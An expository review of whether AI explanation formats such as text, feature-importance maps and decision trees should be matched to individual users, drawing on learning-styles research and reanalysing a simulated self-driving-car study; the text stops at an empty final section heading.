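# Matching the Format of AI Explanations to Individual Users

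## What are explanation formats, and why is one often assumed to suit a task?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of computer science that develops ways to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. Most current systems, such as neural networks, reach a decision through a very large number of numerical operations, and a list of those operations would not help anyone decide whether to trust the result. Researchers therefore build explanations, which are simplified accounts of a decision that a doctor or a passenger in a self-driving car can understand. An explanation format is the form in which this account is presented, such as a chart or a sentence. Many papers call this a "modality".

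### One decision in three formats

Suppose a self-driving car's assistant recommends a left turn at a junction because roadworks block the road to the right. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) put people in a driving simulator with such an assistant and wrote explanations for its advice in three formats.

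The natural-language rationale is a single sentence saying that the car should go left because "there is a construction project in our path if we turn right". A passenger learns the recommended action, the obstacle and its location. The rationale does not cover the road straight ahead, or what the assistant would recommend if the right turn were clear. Reading it takes only ordinary literacy and a moment's attention, but Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Technocratic XAI* that prose explanations can omit uncertainty and create a false sense of understanding. A rationale can also lack faithfulness, meaning it does not report what actually drove the decision.

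The feature-importance map is a picture of the junction with a coloured overlay. In Silva and colleagues' version, a green patch marks the recommended road, red patches mark the roads the assistant rejected, and highlights outline nearby trees and buildings. A passenger who knows the colour code can see at a glance which way to go, but the map doesn't show why a road was rejected. The red patch on the right could mean roadworks or a crash. An ordinary feature-importance map gives even less information, since it shows only how much each part of the image influenced the recommendation.

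A decision tree is a branching chart of true/false tests that lead to a decision. A simplified tree for this junction might start with the test "the right-hand road is the shortest way to the goal". If that is true, the next test is "there are roadworks on that road", and if that is also true, the branch ends in "turn left". Silva and colleagues coloured true tests blue and false ones red, and highlighted the path that led to the advice. The path gives the passenger the reason, and the neighbouring branch shows what the assistant would recommend without the roadworks, which the sentence does not. A large enough tree can show the car's whole policy, the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. The tree doesn't show why the car relies on these tests and not others. It also takes some work to read, because the passenger must start at the top and follow the right branches, and someone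 who has never used a flowchart has to learn how to do that first.

### Format, content and method

These three explanations differ in content as well as form. The tree contains tests that the sentence lacks, and the map does not identify the roadworks. If passengers do better with one of them, the cause could be its format or its content.

The classic account of this distinction is Larkin and Simon's *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987). A text and a diagram can hold the same information, yet one can take more work to use. A text presents information in sequence, while a diagram organises it by location on a plane and often shows what the reader of a text would have to work out, sometimes with great effort. A test of format alone would therefore hold the content fixed. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) came close to that in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness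 of Explainable AI Methodologies*. They derived three other formats from one decision tree that encoded a simulated car's policy: a text built from a template, a more readable version of that text, and a program of if–else statements. Silva and colleagues wrote their explanations by hand, which gave them control over each one but let the content vary along with the form.

Even a change of wording can alter how useful an explanation is. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) identified the parts of a passage that had most influenced a language model's answer to a question, then worded this evidence in several ways. A plain template that quoted the most influential sentence raised a judge's accuracy in predicting the model's answers to other questions by roughly 10 to 17 percentage points. When a second language model rewrote the evidence as one fluent sentence, the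 gain was about 2 points. The judge was also a language model, so the result may not carry over to people. The rewriting may also have lost some of the evidence, in which case the content changed and not only the wording.

The method that produces an explanation is a separate matter again. Two methods turn up throughout the literature.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of an input, such as a text with some words removed, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple model to those outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The simple model's weights show which features influenced that particular decision.

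*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its features. It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Each feature's share is the average change in the expected prediction when that feature is revealed, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed.

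Neither method requires a particular format. For a diagnosis of flu, LIME's output can be a short list of symptoms for and against. For a photograph, it can be the photograph with everything but the decisive patches greyed out. LIME's mathematics also allows its simple model to be a decision tree or a list of rules. Designers can show SHAP values as a bar chart, a table or a verbal summary, as Dhar and colleagues point out. Formats can also be combined. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), text from a language model accompanied LIME charts, SHAP plots and heatmaps, and people's ratings of their own understanding rose for every type of display.

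### What researchers measure

A person's preference is the format they say they like or want to see again. Silva and colleagues measured it with a yes/no question after every junction, while Tambwekar and Gombolay used a questionnaire about things like usefulness and ease of use. Performance is how well the person does the task with a format. Researchers need to measure both, because someone can enjoy a format and learn little from it.

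Simulatability is how well a person can predict what a system will do after seeing its explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) described the basic test in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* and named it forward simulation. A person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, even if that output is wrong.

A single score of this kind mixes what the explanation contributed with what the person would have guessed anyway. Researchers therefore often test twice, without the explanation and then with it, and take the difference. Hong and Roth did this with their language-model judge, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the same two-phase design to people as well as to language models. Tambwekar and Gombolay added a weight for confidence. Over four questions their score is

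$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i^{\text{after}}\,\delta_i^{\text{after}} \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i^{\text{before}}\,\delta_i^{\text{before}}$$

where δ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the person's stated confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Take a person who first answers wrongly with confidence 0.6 and then, with the explanation, answers correctly with confidence 0.8. The gain on that question is 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4. The score also rises when a person merely becomes surer of an answer that was right all along, so it is worth reading next to a plain count of correct answers, which Tambwekar and Gombolay also kept.

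Inappropriate compliance is the share of a system's wrong advice that a person accepts. If the assistant gives eight bad recommendations and the passenger follows two of them, the rate is 25%. A low rate is usually a good sign, but a passenger who rejected all advice would also score zero, so the measure needs a count of overall mistakes beside it. The measure matters because, as Silva and colleagues stress, the mere presence of an explanation can lead people to trust advice blindly.

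Time taken is how long a person considers an explanation before deciding. It is the hardest of these measures to interpret, since a quick decision may mean the explanation was clear or that the person ignored it. Its importance depends on the setting. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast a decision at a patient's bedside, where seconds may matter, with a scientist's study of a large data set, which can take days.

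### One format for each task

Silva and colleagues criticize work in XAI for often assuming that one approach is ideal for each problem. Their examples are decision trees for explaining how to triage patients in an emergency and feature-importance maps for explaining radiology reports.

A chart of checks seems to suit triage because nurses sort patients by working through a series of checks. An image overlay seems to suit radiology because it puts the explanation where the radiologist is already looking. Both formats are matched to the task, without accounting for the individual user. A particular nurse may be slow with charts, and a particular radiologist may find overlays distracting.

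A well-known proposal for the whole field also matches explanation methods to tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large matrix with a row for each real-world task and a column for each explanation method. Each cell would record how well the method worked, for example how much a shallow decision tree helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under thirty. Researchers could then predict which methods would suit a new task, much as online shops use collaborative filtering to recommend products based on other customers' choices. But the shop's matrix has a row for each person, while this one has a single row for everyone who does a task. Doshi-Velez and Kim included users' expertise and available time only among the factors that make one task resemble another.

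The assumption that one format suits a task appears to be common. Silva and colleagues describe existing studies of how people use explanations as almost entirely "one-size-fits-all". Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues (2026), in *PONTE*, apply the same phrase to most current methods, and *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) claims that the approach excludes whole groups of users. These works all argue for personalised explanations, so their descriptions of other research deserve some caution.

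Literature reviews suggest a more mixed picture. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025) counts 76 visual and 50 textual explanations in the work it surveys, but also reports many hybrids of the two and many displays that users can adjust. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) likewise finds that researchers favour text and graphics in user studies, and attributes the slow progress towards explanations users can control to "methodological inertia".

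The assumption that one format suits a task seems to come from inertia, because the early papers do not defend it as a principle. In the original LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that interpretability depends on the audience. They suggested that machine-learning practitioners might cope with a small Bayesian network (a diagram of how probabilities depend on one another), while laypeople might be happier with a few weighted features. They also proposed that the number of features could grow to whatever the user could handle, but they fixed the number for their own experiments and left the rest to future work.

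### From roles to individuals

Some researchers had already begun fitting explanations to people's roles instead of giving everyone the same one. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) released a free IBM Research software toolkit with eight explanation methods, which had grown to ten by *AI Explainability 360* (2021). They started from the idea that people in different positions want different things from an explanation. A doctor may benefit from seeing similar past cases, while a refused loan applicant wants the main reasons and a way to reverse the decision. A regulator needs to understand how the whole system behaves, and a developer needs to know where the model is more or less confident.

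Arya and colleagues guided the choice with a small decision tree of questions, such as whether the explanation should cover one decision or the entire model. In their bank example, a loan officer who wants to check an approval gets a method that finds similar applicants. A refused applicant gets a method that identifies which features of his profile led to the refusal. An executive who wants assurance about the model in general gets a simpler model that approximates the full one.

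So fitting explanations to people is not new. But the bank example is mostly about content, because the officer and the applicant have different questions and need different information. Any two loan officers who give the same answers to the questions in the tree arrive at the same method.

Later work also matches the format itself to people's roles. Dhar and colleagues divide people into developers, operators such as doctors who act on a system's output, validators such as auditors, and subjects such as patients. They match numerical formats to developers and text to the other groups. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, sort people by technical skill instead. When nobody does this, they write, engineers hand over a plot of influential variables and believe they have been transparent, while the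 decision-makers who look at it want to know what would happen if they intervened.

People in the same role still differ a good deal. Dhar and colleagues give the example of a senior cardiologist and an overburdened medical resident. Both are operators, and a design for clinicians would give them the same ranked bar chart, but they may differ in how much time they have and how far they trust automation. Fitting the format to each person could mean a chart for one and a sentence for the other, even for the same patient and prediction.

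Tambwekar and Gombolay call for this step when they complain that existing methods "gloss over" the individual. In *Personalized XAI for AI-driven Personalization*, Conati, Verbert and colleagues go further. They argue that even within one application, the best form of explanation may vary between users, and for the same user at different times. It may depend on lasting traits such as cognitive abilities and personality, and on passing states such as attention and emotion.

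Fitting explanations to individuals also requires information that a job title does not supply, such as which of a bank's loan officers read charts easily. One expert interviewed for *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* complained that the AI "doesn't really know what my knowledge level is". To get this information, Conati and colleagues propose a loop in which the system observes the user's behavior, such as eye movements or clicks, infers the relevant traits, and adapts its explanations to them.

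### The argument in four premises

The case for choosing a format person by person can be written as four premises and a conclusion.

1. People who face the same task differ in background and taste.
2. These differences change what they understand from an explanation in a given format.
3. A system can detect the differences, whether by asking people, testing them or observing their behaviour.
4. Acting on the differences improves results compared with showing everyone the same format.

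Therefore designers should choose the format for each person, and not once for the whole task.

Most of this reasoning comes from Silva and colleagues. They start with users' diverse experiences and preferences, and argue that if preferences and expertise affect whether an explanation succeeds, the natural next step is to identify which format to show each user for each decision. The third premise comes mainly from Conati and colleagues.

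A reader can accept some of the premises and reject others. People might prefer different formats but all understand the same one best. Or they might need different formats, but no system could tell in time who needed which. In that case, a designer could let people choose from a menu, which makes the third premise unnecessary but relies on people choosing the format that helps them over the one they enjoy.

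## What would show that different people need different formats?

The second premise is that people's differences change what they understand from a given format. A finding that different groups do best with different formats would support choosing a format for each person to improve performance. Studies of how people use explanations may also find that one format is better on average, that people's preferences vary, or that a trait predicts how well people do with one format. These three findings can seem to bear on the premise, but they don't support choosing a format for each person to improve performance.

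### Why only a crossover counts

Suppose researchers show each passenger in a simulated car either a text explanation or a decision tree, then score the passenger out of ten on how well they predict what the car will do.

If the text is better on average, that is a reason to show it to everyone. Some passengers might still have done better with the tree, but an average is not evidence that they would have.

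If half the passengers ask for the text and half for the tree, their preferences differ. Psychologists have studied such differences at length in education, where many teachers believe that lessons should fit each student's "learning style". Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues reviewed the evidence for that belief in *Learning Styles* (2008). They accept that students have fairly stable preferences, but point out that a preference implies nothing about which kind of teaching works best. They cite experiments by Massa and Mayer (2006), in which college students who said they liked pictures tended to choose pictorial help during an electronics lesson, but the students' preferences were barely related to their measured visual and verbal abilities.

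A trait may also predict how well people do with one format without showing which format is best for them. Suppose programmers score 8 with the tree and 9 with the text, while other passengers score 5 with the tree and 6 with the text. Everyone should then get the text, even though programmers do better with the tree than other passengers do. A study that tests only the tree cannot rule this out.

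In a crossover interaction, one format works best for one group of people and a different format works best for another. For example, programmers might score 8 with the tree and 7 with the text, while other passengers score 5 with the tree and 6 with the text. Giving each group its better format would then produce higher scores than giving everyone the same format. It doesn't matter that the programmers outscore the others with both formats, because the relevant comparison is between formats within each group.

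Lines on a graph can cross even when both groups do better with the same format. Suppose programmers score 9 with the text and 4 with the tree, while other passengers score 7 and 6. Both groups do better with the text. But programmers outscore the others with the text and score lower with the tree, so the groups' lines cross if the formats are on the horizontal axis. Pashler and colleagues therefore count a crossover only if the lines cross when the groups are on the horizontal axis.

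The result is borderline if the tree helps programmers and makes no difference to anyone else. Showing everyone the tree would then produce the best possible scores, but matching could still be worthwhile if the tree has a drawback, such as taking longer to read.

### How much matching could gain

A crossover can be real and still too small to justify the trouble of sorting people. The gain from matching is the average score when each person gets their own best format, minus the average score when everyone gets the best single format:

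$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_f \mu_{if} \;-\; \max_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mu_{if}$$

Here N is the number of people, and μ with subscripts i and f is the average score person i would get with format f over very many trials.

In a hypothetical group of ten people, seven score 8 with text and 6 with a tree, and the other three score 5 with text and 7 with a tree. Text for everyone gives an average of (7 × 8 + 3 × 5) / 10 = 7.1, and trees for everyone give 6.3, so text is the best single format. If each person gets their own best format, the average is (7 × 8 + 3 × 7) / 10 = 7.7. Matching therefore raises the average by 0.6 points over text for everyone, because three people switch to the tree and improve by 2 points each.

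That figure assumes the designer knows which format suits each person. Suppose instead that a system identifies that format correctly 80% of the time. Most of the three get the tree, but some of the seven get it too, and lose 2 points. The gain falls to 0.2. At 70% accuracy it is zero, and below that people would do better if everyone got the text. The system has to be more accurate when the groups are more unequal in size.

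The measured benefit of matching also depends on what it is compared with. Many experiments compare people who got their matching format with people who got the wrong one. In the example, giving everyone the wrong format produces an average of 5.7, so matching appears to be worth 2 points. But a designer's realistic alternative is to give everyone text, and the benefit over that is less than a third as large.

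### How chance imitates a gain

The formula uses each person's long-run average, which nobody can observe. Researchers have only a limited number of scores per person, and these vary by chance. For example, a passenger may have been distracted at one junction or guessed correctly by luck at another.

If text and trees were equally good for every passenger, and each passenger were scored once with each, about half would still score higher with the text and half with the tree by chance. This would look like evidence that people need different formats. If the researchers then took each person's higher score as the result of matching, they would find a gain where none exists.

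The size of this false gain is easy to work out. The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. If the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the gap has an average size of 2/√π, or about 1.13. So the expected false gain is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,E\,|X_1 - X_2| = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56$$

This false gain is almost as large as the true gain of 0.6 in the example above. With three equally good formats it rises to about 0.85, because there are more chances for a lucky score. Averaging each person's score over more trials reduces it slowly. With two formats, the false gain is still 0.28 after four trials per format and 0.14 after sixteen.

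To separate real differences between people from luck, researchers can choose the format on some trials and score it on others. Suppose each passenger sees ten junctions with text and ten with trees. The researchers use half of each set to pick that passenger's better format and the best single format for the whole group, then compare the two choices on the remaining junctions. If a passenger did better with trees only by luck, the expected gain is zero, but if the passenger really does understand trees better, the advantage should appear again.

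This procedure will usually give a smaller gain than the formula, because a choice based on five trials per format is sometimes wrong. A real system would make such mistakes too, so the smaller figure is closer to what a designer could expect.

### What different study designs can reveal

In a between-subjects study, each person sees only one format. Researchers can compare the average scores, and if they measured a trait beforehand, they can also check whether the best format differs between people with high and low levels of it. They cannot tell which format is best for any individual, because nobody saw both. If the text group scores 1 point higher on average, text might raise everyone's score by 1 point, or it might raise half of the scores by 4 points and lower the other half by 2.

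In a within-subjects study, each person sees every format, so researchers can directly compare a person's scores across formats. One trial per format is not enough, for the reasons just given. The order of the formats can also distort the comparison. A passenger who has already studied a tree knows more about the car when the text appears, and so may do better with the text even if it is not the better format for them. Researchers usually show half the people the text first and half the tree first, which balances this practice effect in the group average but leaves it in each individual's comparison. Mixing the formats from trial to trial is safer when the aim is to choose for individuals, although knowledge gained from one format can still help with the other.

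### The precedent of learning styles

The idea that teaching should match learning styles is the closest precedent for personalised explanation formats. Its best-known version sorts students into types, such as visual and auditory learners, and predicts that each type will learn more from its preferred kind of material. Pashler and colleagues set four conditions for a fair test:

1. Researchers divide the learners into at least two groups by style.
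2. They randomly assign the learners within each group to different teaching methods.
3. Everyone takes the same test.
4. The method that produces the best scores in one group differs from the method that produces the best scores in another.

When they searched a literature of several thousand articles, they found only one study that even arguably met all four. Sternberg and colleagues (1999) sorted gifted high-school students by whether their analytical, creative or practical ability stood out, and found that students did better on some assessments when a summer psychology course emphasised their strength. But only about a third of the students fell into these groups, and the researchers got this result after removing outliers for reasons they did not specify. Several well-designed studies found no benefit from matching. Massa and Mayer, for instance, used nearly 20 measures to sort visual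 from verbal learners, and found no benefit from matching help screens to the learner with any of them.

In *Matching Learning Style to Instructional Method*, Rogowsky, Calhoun and Tallal later built an experiment on the four conditions. Adults with a visual or an auditory style either read or listened to passages from a history book, then answered written questions. In both groups, people whose format matched their style scored slightly lower than the others. Tambwekar and Gombolay likewise found no effect of visual or verbal style in their study of explanations of a simulated car's policy.

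Summaries of the wider evidence give different average effects. Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025) describes a synthesis of 17 meta-analyses, in which studies that tested matching had an effect size of 0.04 standard deviations, practically zero. Correlational studies had a more favourable average correlation of 0.24, but they often confused learning styles with learning strategies. But pooling 21 experiments with 1,712 learners gives matched instruction an advantage of about 0.3 standard deviations over unmatched instruction.

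That is weak evidence for matching, because most of the 21 experiments fell short of accepted quality standards, and the average can be positive even when both groups do better with the same format. In an experiment by Rassaei (2018), students of English read passages with pop-up definitions, either as text or as audio. Auditory learners did much better with audio, and visual learners did slightly better with it too. Averaging the two groups' results gives a positive effect of matching, even though the sensible conclusion is to give everyone audio.

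The share of crossovers is more informative. Across the 21 experiments, matching helped learners of at least two styles on only 11 of 42 outcome measures, or 26%. Even that share may be too high, because any advantage counted, however small. If the formats were equally good for everyone, each group would score higher with its matching format about half the time by chance, and two groups would both do so about a quarter of the time. Not all of the crossovers look like chance. When Kassaian (2007) taught students new vocabulary, visual and auditory learners each did better with their own format, by 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations. But the experiments that found crossovers share no obvious feature that a designer could use to predict when matching will help.

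Expectations may explain some of the apparent benefits of matching. Moser and Zumbach (2015) gave students a learning-styles test and then told them, falsely, that they were visualisers or verbalisers. The students scored higher with materials that matched the false label, while matching their real test results brought no benefit. In most experiments on learning styles, researchers ask about preferences just before the lesson, which could easily create similar expectations without any deception. An AI system that tells users it has picked the right format for them could produce the same effect.

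### The defenders' replies

Defenders of learning styles mostly answer that they never meant teachers to match instruction to each student's style. Felder (2010), in *Are Learning Styles Invalid?*, argues that teachers should balance their methods so that every student sometimes works in a preferred way and sometimes practises a less comfortable one. Teachers can do this without knowing which student has which style. Harvey Silver and Matthew Perini, in ASCD's *Responding to the Research* (2010), likewise recommend teaching to the full range of styles. This may be good advice for teachers, but it doesn't support a system that picks one format per person.

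Felder also claims that students learn more when teaching suits their style, and cites studies of engineering students. "Intuitive" learners, who are comfortable with theory, did better in theoretical courses whose exams rewarded speed. "Sensing" learners, who prefer concrete facts, did better in courses that required careful observation. Pashler and colleagues reject this kind of crossing pattern as evidence. The courses had different content and exams, so the results show that students have different strengths, but not that a sensing learner would have understood the theory better with different teaching.

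Silver and Perini also object that test scores are not all that matters, since talking about styles can make students more engaged. Similarly, a passenger who gets a favourite format may be more willing to read the explanation. That could be worthwhile, but it is a separate benefit from understanding the car better.

The poor record of learning styles does not settle whether different people need different explanation formats. A lesson has to be remembered, while an explanation may only have to support one decision. Pashler and colleagues themselves warn that many versions of the learning-styles idea remain untested. Still, the record is a good reason to ask for evidence of a crossover before believing that one exists.

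### When help for novices hinders experts

Sorting people by what they can do or already know has worked better than sorting them by style. In 1957 the psychologist Lee Cronbach called for research on aptitude-treatment interactions, in which the best teaching method depends on a student's measured abilities. A common hypothesis was that weaker students need structured lessons and stronger students do better with more freedom.

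Pashler and colleagues report mixed results. Cramer and colleagues (1989) taught fractions to fourth-graders and found a clear crossover on the harder problems. Children who were good at mentally reorganising a figure did better when they worked through examples at their own pace, and the others did better with a teacher-led lesson. Other studies found no interaction. In a ninth-grade social-studies class, the pattern was reversed on multiple-choice questions, with able students doing best with lectures and weaker students with less structured discussion and research.

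More specific abilities may be a better guide. Callender and McDaniel (2007) gave college students a textbook chapter with or without embedded questions. The questions helped students who have trouble building a coherent picture of what they read, at least on the material the questions covered. Students without this trouble learned less of the remaining material when the chapter included questions. The experiment used a single chapter, so it needs repeating.

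The most consistent results concern prior knowledge. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reviews dozens of experiments in which an aid that helped beginners stopped helping, or did harm, once people knew the subject. The proposed reason is that working memory can handle only a few new items at once. Beginners need guidance because they would otherwise have to search for the answer by trial and error. People who already know the material have to reconcile the guidance with what they know, which takes effort they could have spent on the task.

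In one of these experiments, trainees studied electrical wiring diagrams either alone or with explanatory text embedded in them. At first, trainees who had the text scored 1.67 standard deviations higher on a test of how the circuits worked. After intensive training, those who had the diagram alone scored 0.44 standard deviations higher. In a study of middle-school chemistry students, adding icons, such as a burner to indicate temperature, to the words and numbers in a simulation similarly helped students who knew little science and hindered those who knew more. But when the simulation became more complex, the icons helped both groups.

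A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues supports the general pattern. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, it covered 60 studies and found that more support improved novices' learning by about 0.51 standard deviations and reduced that of knowledgeable students by about 0.43. The first effect is larger, so The eLearning Coach points out that giving novices help matters more than withholding it from experts. A designer choosing one version for a mixed audience, and weighing everyone equally, should therefore lean towards more help unless experts clearly outnumber novices. Matching the amount of help to each person should do better than either version alone, but Learning and the Brain notes that no exact line separates a novice from an expert.

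Most of this research varies how much help people get, so it concerns content at least as much as format. For example, the wiring text contained information that the bare diagram did not. An experiment by Yeung and colleagues (1998), which Kalyuga also reviews, comes closer to testing format. Students read a passage with definitions of unfamiliar words either directly above each word or in a glossary at the end. Fifth-graders understood the passage better with the definitions above the words, while university students understood it better with the glossary.

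Expertise, unlike a fixed style, also changes. The same wiring trainees who needed the text at the start did better without it a few weeks later. A system that chose their format from a questionnaire on the first day would have had to check again before the course ended.

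## Do people predict a robot's behaviour better from a tree, a text or a program?

The best version of a lesson can depend on what the learner already knows, so the best explanation of an AI system might depend on what the user knows about computing. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, tested this with a simulated self-driving car. They gave each of 231 people one of four explanations of how the car makes decisions, then measured how well each person could predict what it would do.

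### Four accounts of the same car

The car drove along a three-lane, one-way highway. Its policy was a decision tree with three levels of tests, giving seven tests and eight endings. One path might check whether a car is close ahead, whether that car is slower and whether the left lane is free, and then end in "move left". The policy came from a set of 200 that online workers had designed for an earlier project, and none of the others was larger.

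Each group saw the policy in one of four formats: the tree, the basic text generated from a template, the simplified text with plainer wording and indentation, or the if–else program. Tambwekar and Gombolay describe all four as sound and complete, meaning each represents the policy accurately and leaves nothing out.

Participants came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and took about 18 minutes. They first watched a one-minute video of the car driving. In half of the study the car reached a finish line, and in the other half it crashed, although the same policy drove it in both. They then watched four eight-second clips and predicted what the car would do next in each, choosing from five options and rating their confidence. The options were sequences such as "move right and speed up", and some included a crash, so participants sometimes had to foresee a mistake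 to answer well. Next, they answered the same four questions again with the help of an explanation. Finally, they filled in a questionnaire about usefulness, ease of use, attitude, trust and whether they would want to use such a system.

The main measure was the confidence-weighted score, which is a person's total after the explanation minus their total before it. Each right answer adds the person's confidence to the total, and each wrong answer subtracts it. Suppose someone first gets two answers right and two wrong, all with confidence 0.6, for a total of 0. With the explanation, they get three right with confidence 0.8 and one wrong with confidence 0.4, for a total of 3 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 2.0. Their score is 2.0 − 0 = 2.0. Scores can range from −8 to 8.

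The study has appeared in four versions. Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, a longer paper about turning people's written instructions into policies for robots. Tambwekar and Gombolay released a separate preprint in 2023, and the journal article came out in July 2024. Tambwekar (2024) then included the study in a doctoral dissertation, *Human-Centered Specification and Explanation for Mixed-Initiative Interactions*.

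The number of participants and the main estimates are identical in all four versions. The 2023 preprint mixes up "before" and "after" in its definition of the score, and the journal article corrects this. According to the 2022 paper, the basic text came from the set of policies, where people had described their own trees in words, but according to the later versions, a template produced it. The figures below come from the 2024 article, except for a few that appear only in the 2022 paper.

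### The tree helped most, but people rated the text as more useful

Tambwekar and Gombolay analysed the results with regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. People with the tree got an estimated 1.26 more questions right than people with the simplified text, and 1.14 more than people with the basic text. These are large differences on a four-question test, where guessing would get 0.8 questions right on average. Compared with people who had the simplified text, people with the tree scored 2.52 points higher on the confidence-weighted score, and people with the program scored 1.41 points higher.

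The tree may have done well because a reader has to answer only three of its seven tests to reach the car's action, while someone with a text has to find the sentences that apply to the clip. One participant complained that the simplified text had separate statements for left and right that could have been combined. Simplifying the wording seems not to have improved people's predictions, since both texts trailed the tree by about the same amount.

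In the questionnaire, however, participants rated the simplified text most useful, and significantly more useful than the tree or the program. They found the program harder to use than the other three formats, even though it had raised their prediction scores more than the simplified text had.

The conflict between tree and text is narrower than the article's abstract suggests, though. The abstract describes language-based explanations in general as more usable, but only the simplified text differed significantly from the tree, and only in usefulness. The article reports no significant difference in ease of use between the tree and either text, and no effect of format on trust. People said they would rather use the simplified text than the program, but the statistical test named for that result is meant for paired ratings, and each person in this study rated only one format.

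Here, a "preference" for the simplified text means that the people who received it gave higher ratings than the people who received the tree. Nobody compared the two side by side, and the questions were about "this explainable agent", not the format. Ratings can also depend on things that have little to do with understanding. Participants who had watched the car finish its drive had a more favourable attitude than those who had watched it crash, but they did not predict its behaviour any better.

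The averages alone do not show that explanations must consider each user's disposition, although Tambwekar and Gombolay take the mismatch between ratings and predictions as a clear sign of this. If every participant understood the tree best and liked the text best, the averages would show the same mismatch, but there would be no reason to give different people different formats. A designer would still have to choose whether to favour understanding or approval, but could choose once for everyone.

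### Did computing experience reverse the result?

Participants rated their own experience of computer science on a four-point scale from "very inexperienced" to "very experienced". The article reports that people with low experience had "significantly improved relative prediction scores" with the simplified text compared with the tree, by an estimated 2.16 points. The estimated improvement over the program was 1.44 points. The article concludes that more experience favours trees and programs over text.

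This sounds like a crossover interaction, with text best for novices and trees best for people who know some computing, but that depends on what the 2.16 points refer to.

Suppose they are a plain comparison, so that people with little experience scored 2.16 points higher with the simplified text than with the tree. That would be a true reversal, but it is hard to square with the tree's overall lead. Only 46 participants reported any computing experience, so the other 185 made up 80% of the sample. If those 185 did 2.16 points better with the text, the experienced minority must have done about 21 points better with the tree to give the tree an overall lead of 2.52. The largest difference the scale allows is 16. (This takes "low experience" to mean the 185, and assumes that random assignment spread them evenly over the formats.)

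It is more likely that both numbers come from the same regression, and that 2.16 is the amount by which the tree's lead shrinks among people with little experience. Their lead with the tree would then be 2.52 − 2.16 = 0.36 points. The 2022 paper by Tambwekar and colleagues gives similar estimates for the number of correct answers, so the same subtraction is possible there:

| Comparison | People with computing experience | People with little or none |
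|---|---|---|
| Tree minus simplified text, score | 2.52 | 0.36 |
| Program minus simplified text, score | 1.41 | −0.02 |
| Tree minus simplified text, correct answers | 1.26 | 0.25 |
| Tree minus basic text, correct answers | 1.14 | 0.09 |

The standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each estimate, fit this reading. They are 0.558 for the tree's lead and 0.611 for the change in that lead, about what one would expect if the first estimate came from the 46 experienced people and the second from comparing them with everyone else. A later change in wording also fits. In the 2022 paper, inexperienced people are described as having "significantly better prediction scores" with the simplified text, and the later versions add the word "relative".

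If this reading of the table is right, the tree's headline lead of 2.52 points would describe only the experienced participants, roughly a dozen people per format. Averaged over the whole sample, the tree would still lead, but by about 0.8 points on the score and a little under half a question, much less than the published estimates.

The second is that matching formats to people's computing experience would gain nothing over showing everyone the tree, because the tree would be the best format for experienced people and, by a very small margin, for everyone else. None of the versions gives the average score for each combination of format and experience, or explains how the regression coded experience. The best format may therefore still differ between the two groups, but the published figures do not establish that it does.

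There may still be a more modest reason to treat people differently. If inexperienced people understand the car about equally well from a tree and from a simplified text, a designer can give them whichever they find more useful. The sample as a whole, four-fifths of whom had no computing experience, found the simplified text more useful. Experienced people would get the tree, because they seem to get more than a quarter fewer questions right with the text. This matching wouldn't improve average performance, but it could make an explanation more welcome with little loss of understanding.

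Experience also affected the usefulness ratings, with both texts having a smaller advantage over the program among more experienced people. Tambwekar and Gombolay transformed the ratings before analysing them, so the estimates are not in questionnaire points, and it is unclear whether the most experienced people rated the program above the texts.

### What participants wrote

After the second round of predictions, participants described working with their explanation. People with little programming experience often found the program confusing and discouraging. One called it "functionally useless" for the task. Another wrote that it had made them "second guess" their first choice, and that if it was meant to be reassuring, it wasn't. An explanation that a person can't read may therefore shake their confidence in an answer that was right.

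One participant wanted animated instructions showing how the tree's rules applied to the video. Another found that the tree helped them focus on the other car that mattered most to the AI's decision. Tambwekar and colleagues confirm that this was accurate, because the closest car is the most important factor in the policy. A participant given the simplified text wrote that it "really helped" by showing how the car would interact with its surroundings.

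These comments make it plausible that individuals differ, but they can't show which format would have been best for anyone. The person who found the program useless might have found the tree useless too, and the one who praised the text might have predicted the car's behaviour better with the tree, as the average participant did.

What people say about how they learn can be misleading. Across the whole sample, a questionnaire on visual and verbal style predicted neither how well people did with each format nor how they rated it. One participant with a text explanation wrote that they were "better with visual learning", so they ignored the text and relied on what they had seen in the video. A system that took such statements at face value would give this person a picture or a tree.

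### What the design leaves open

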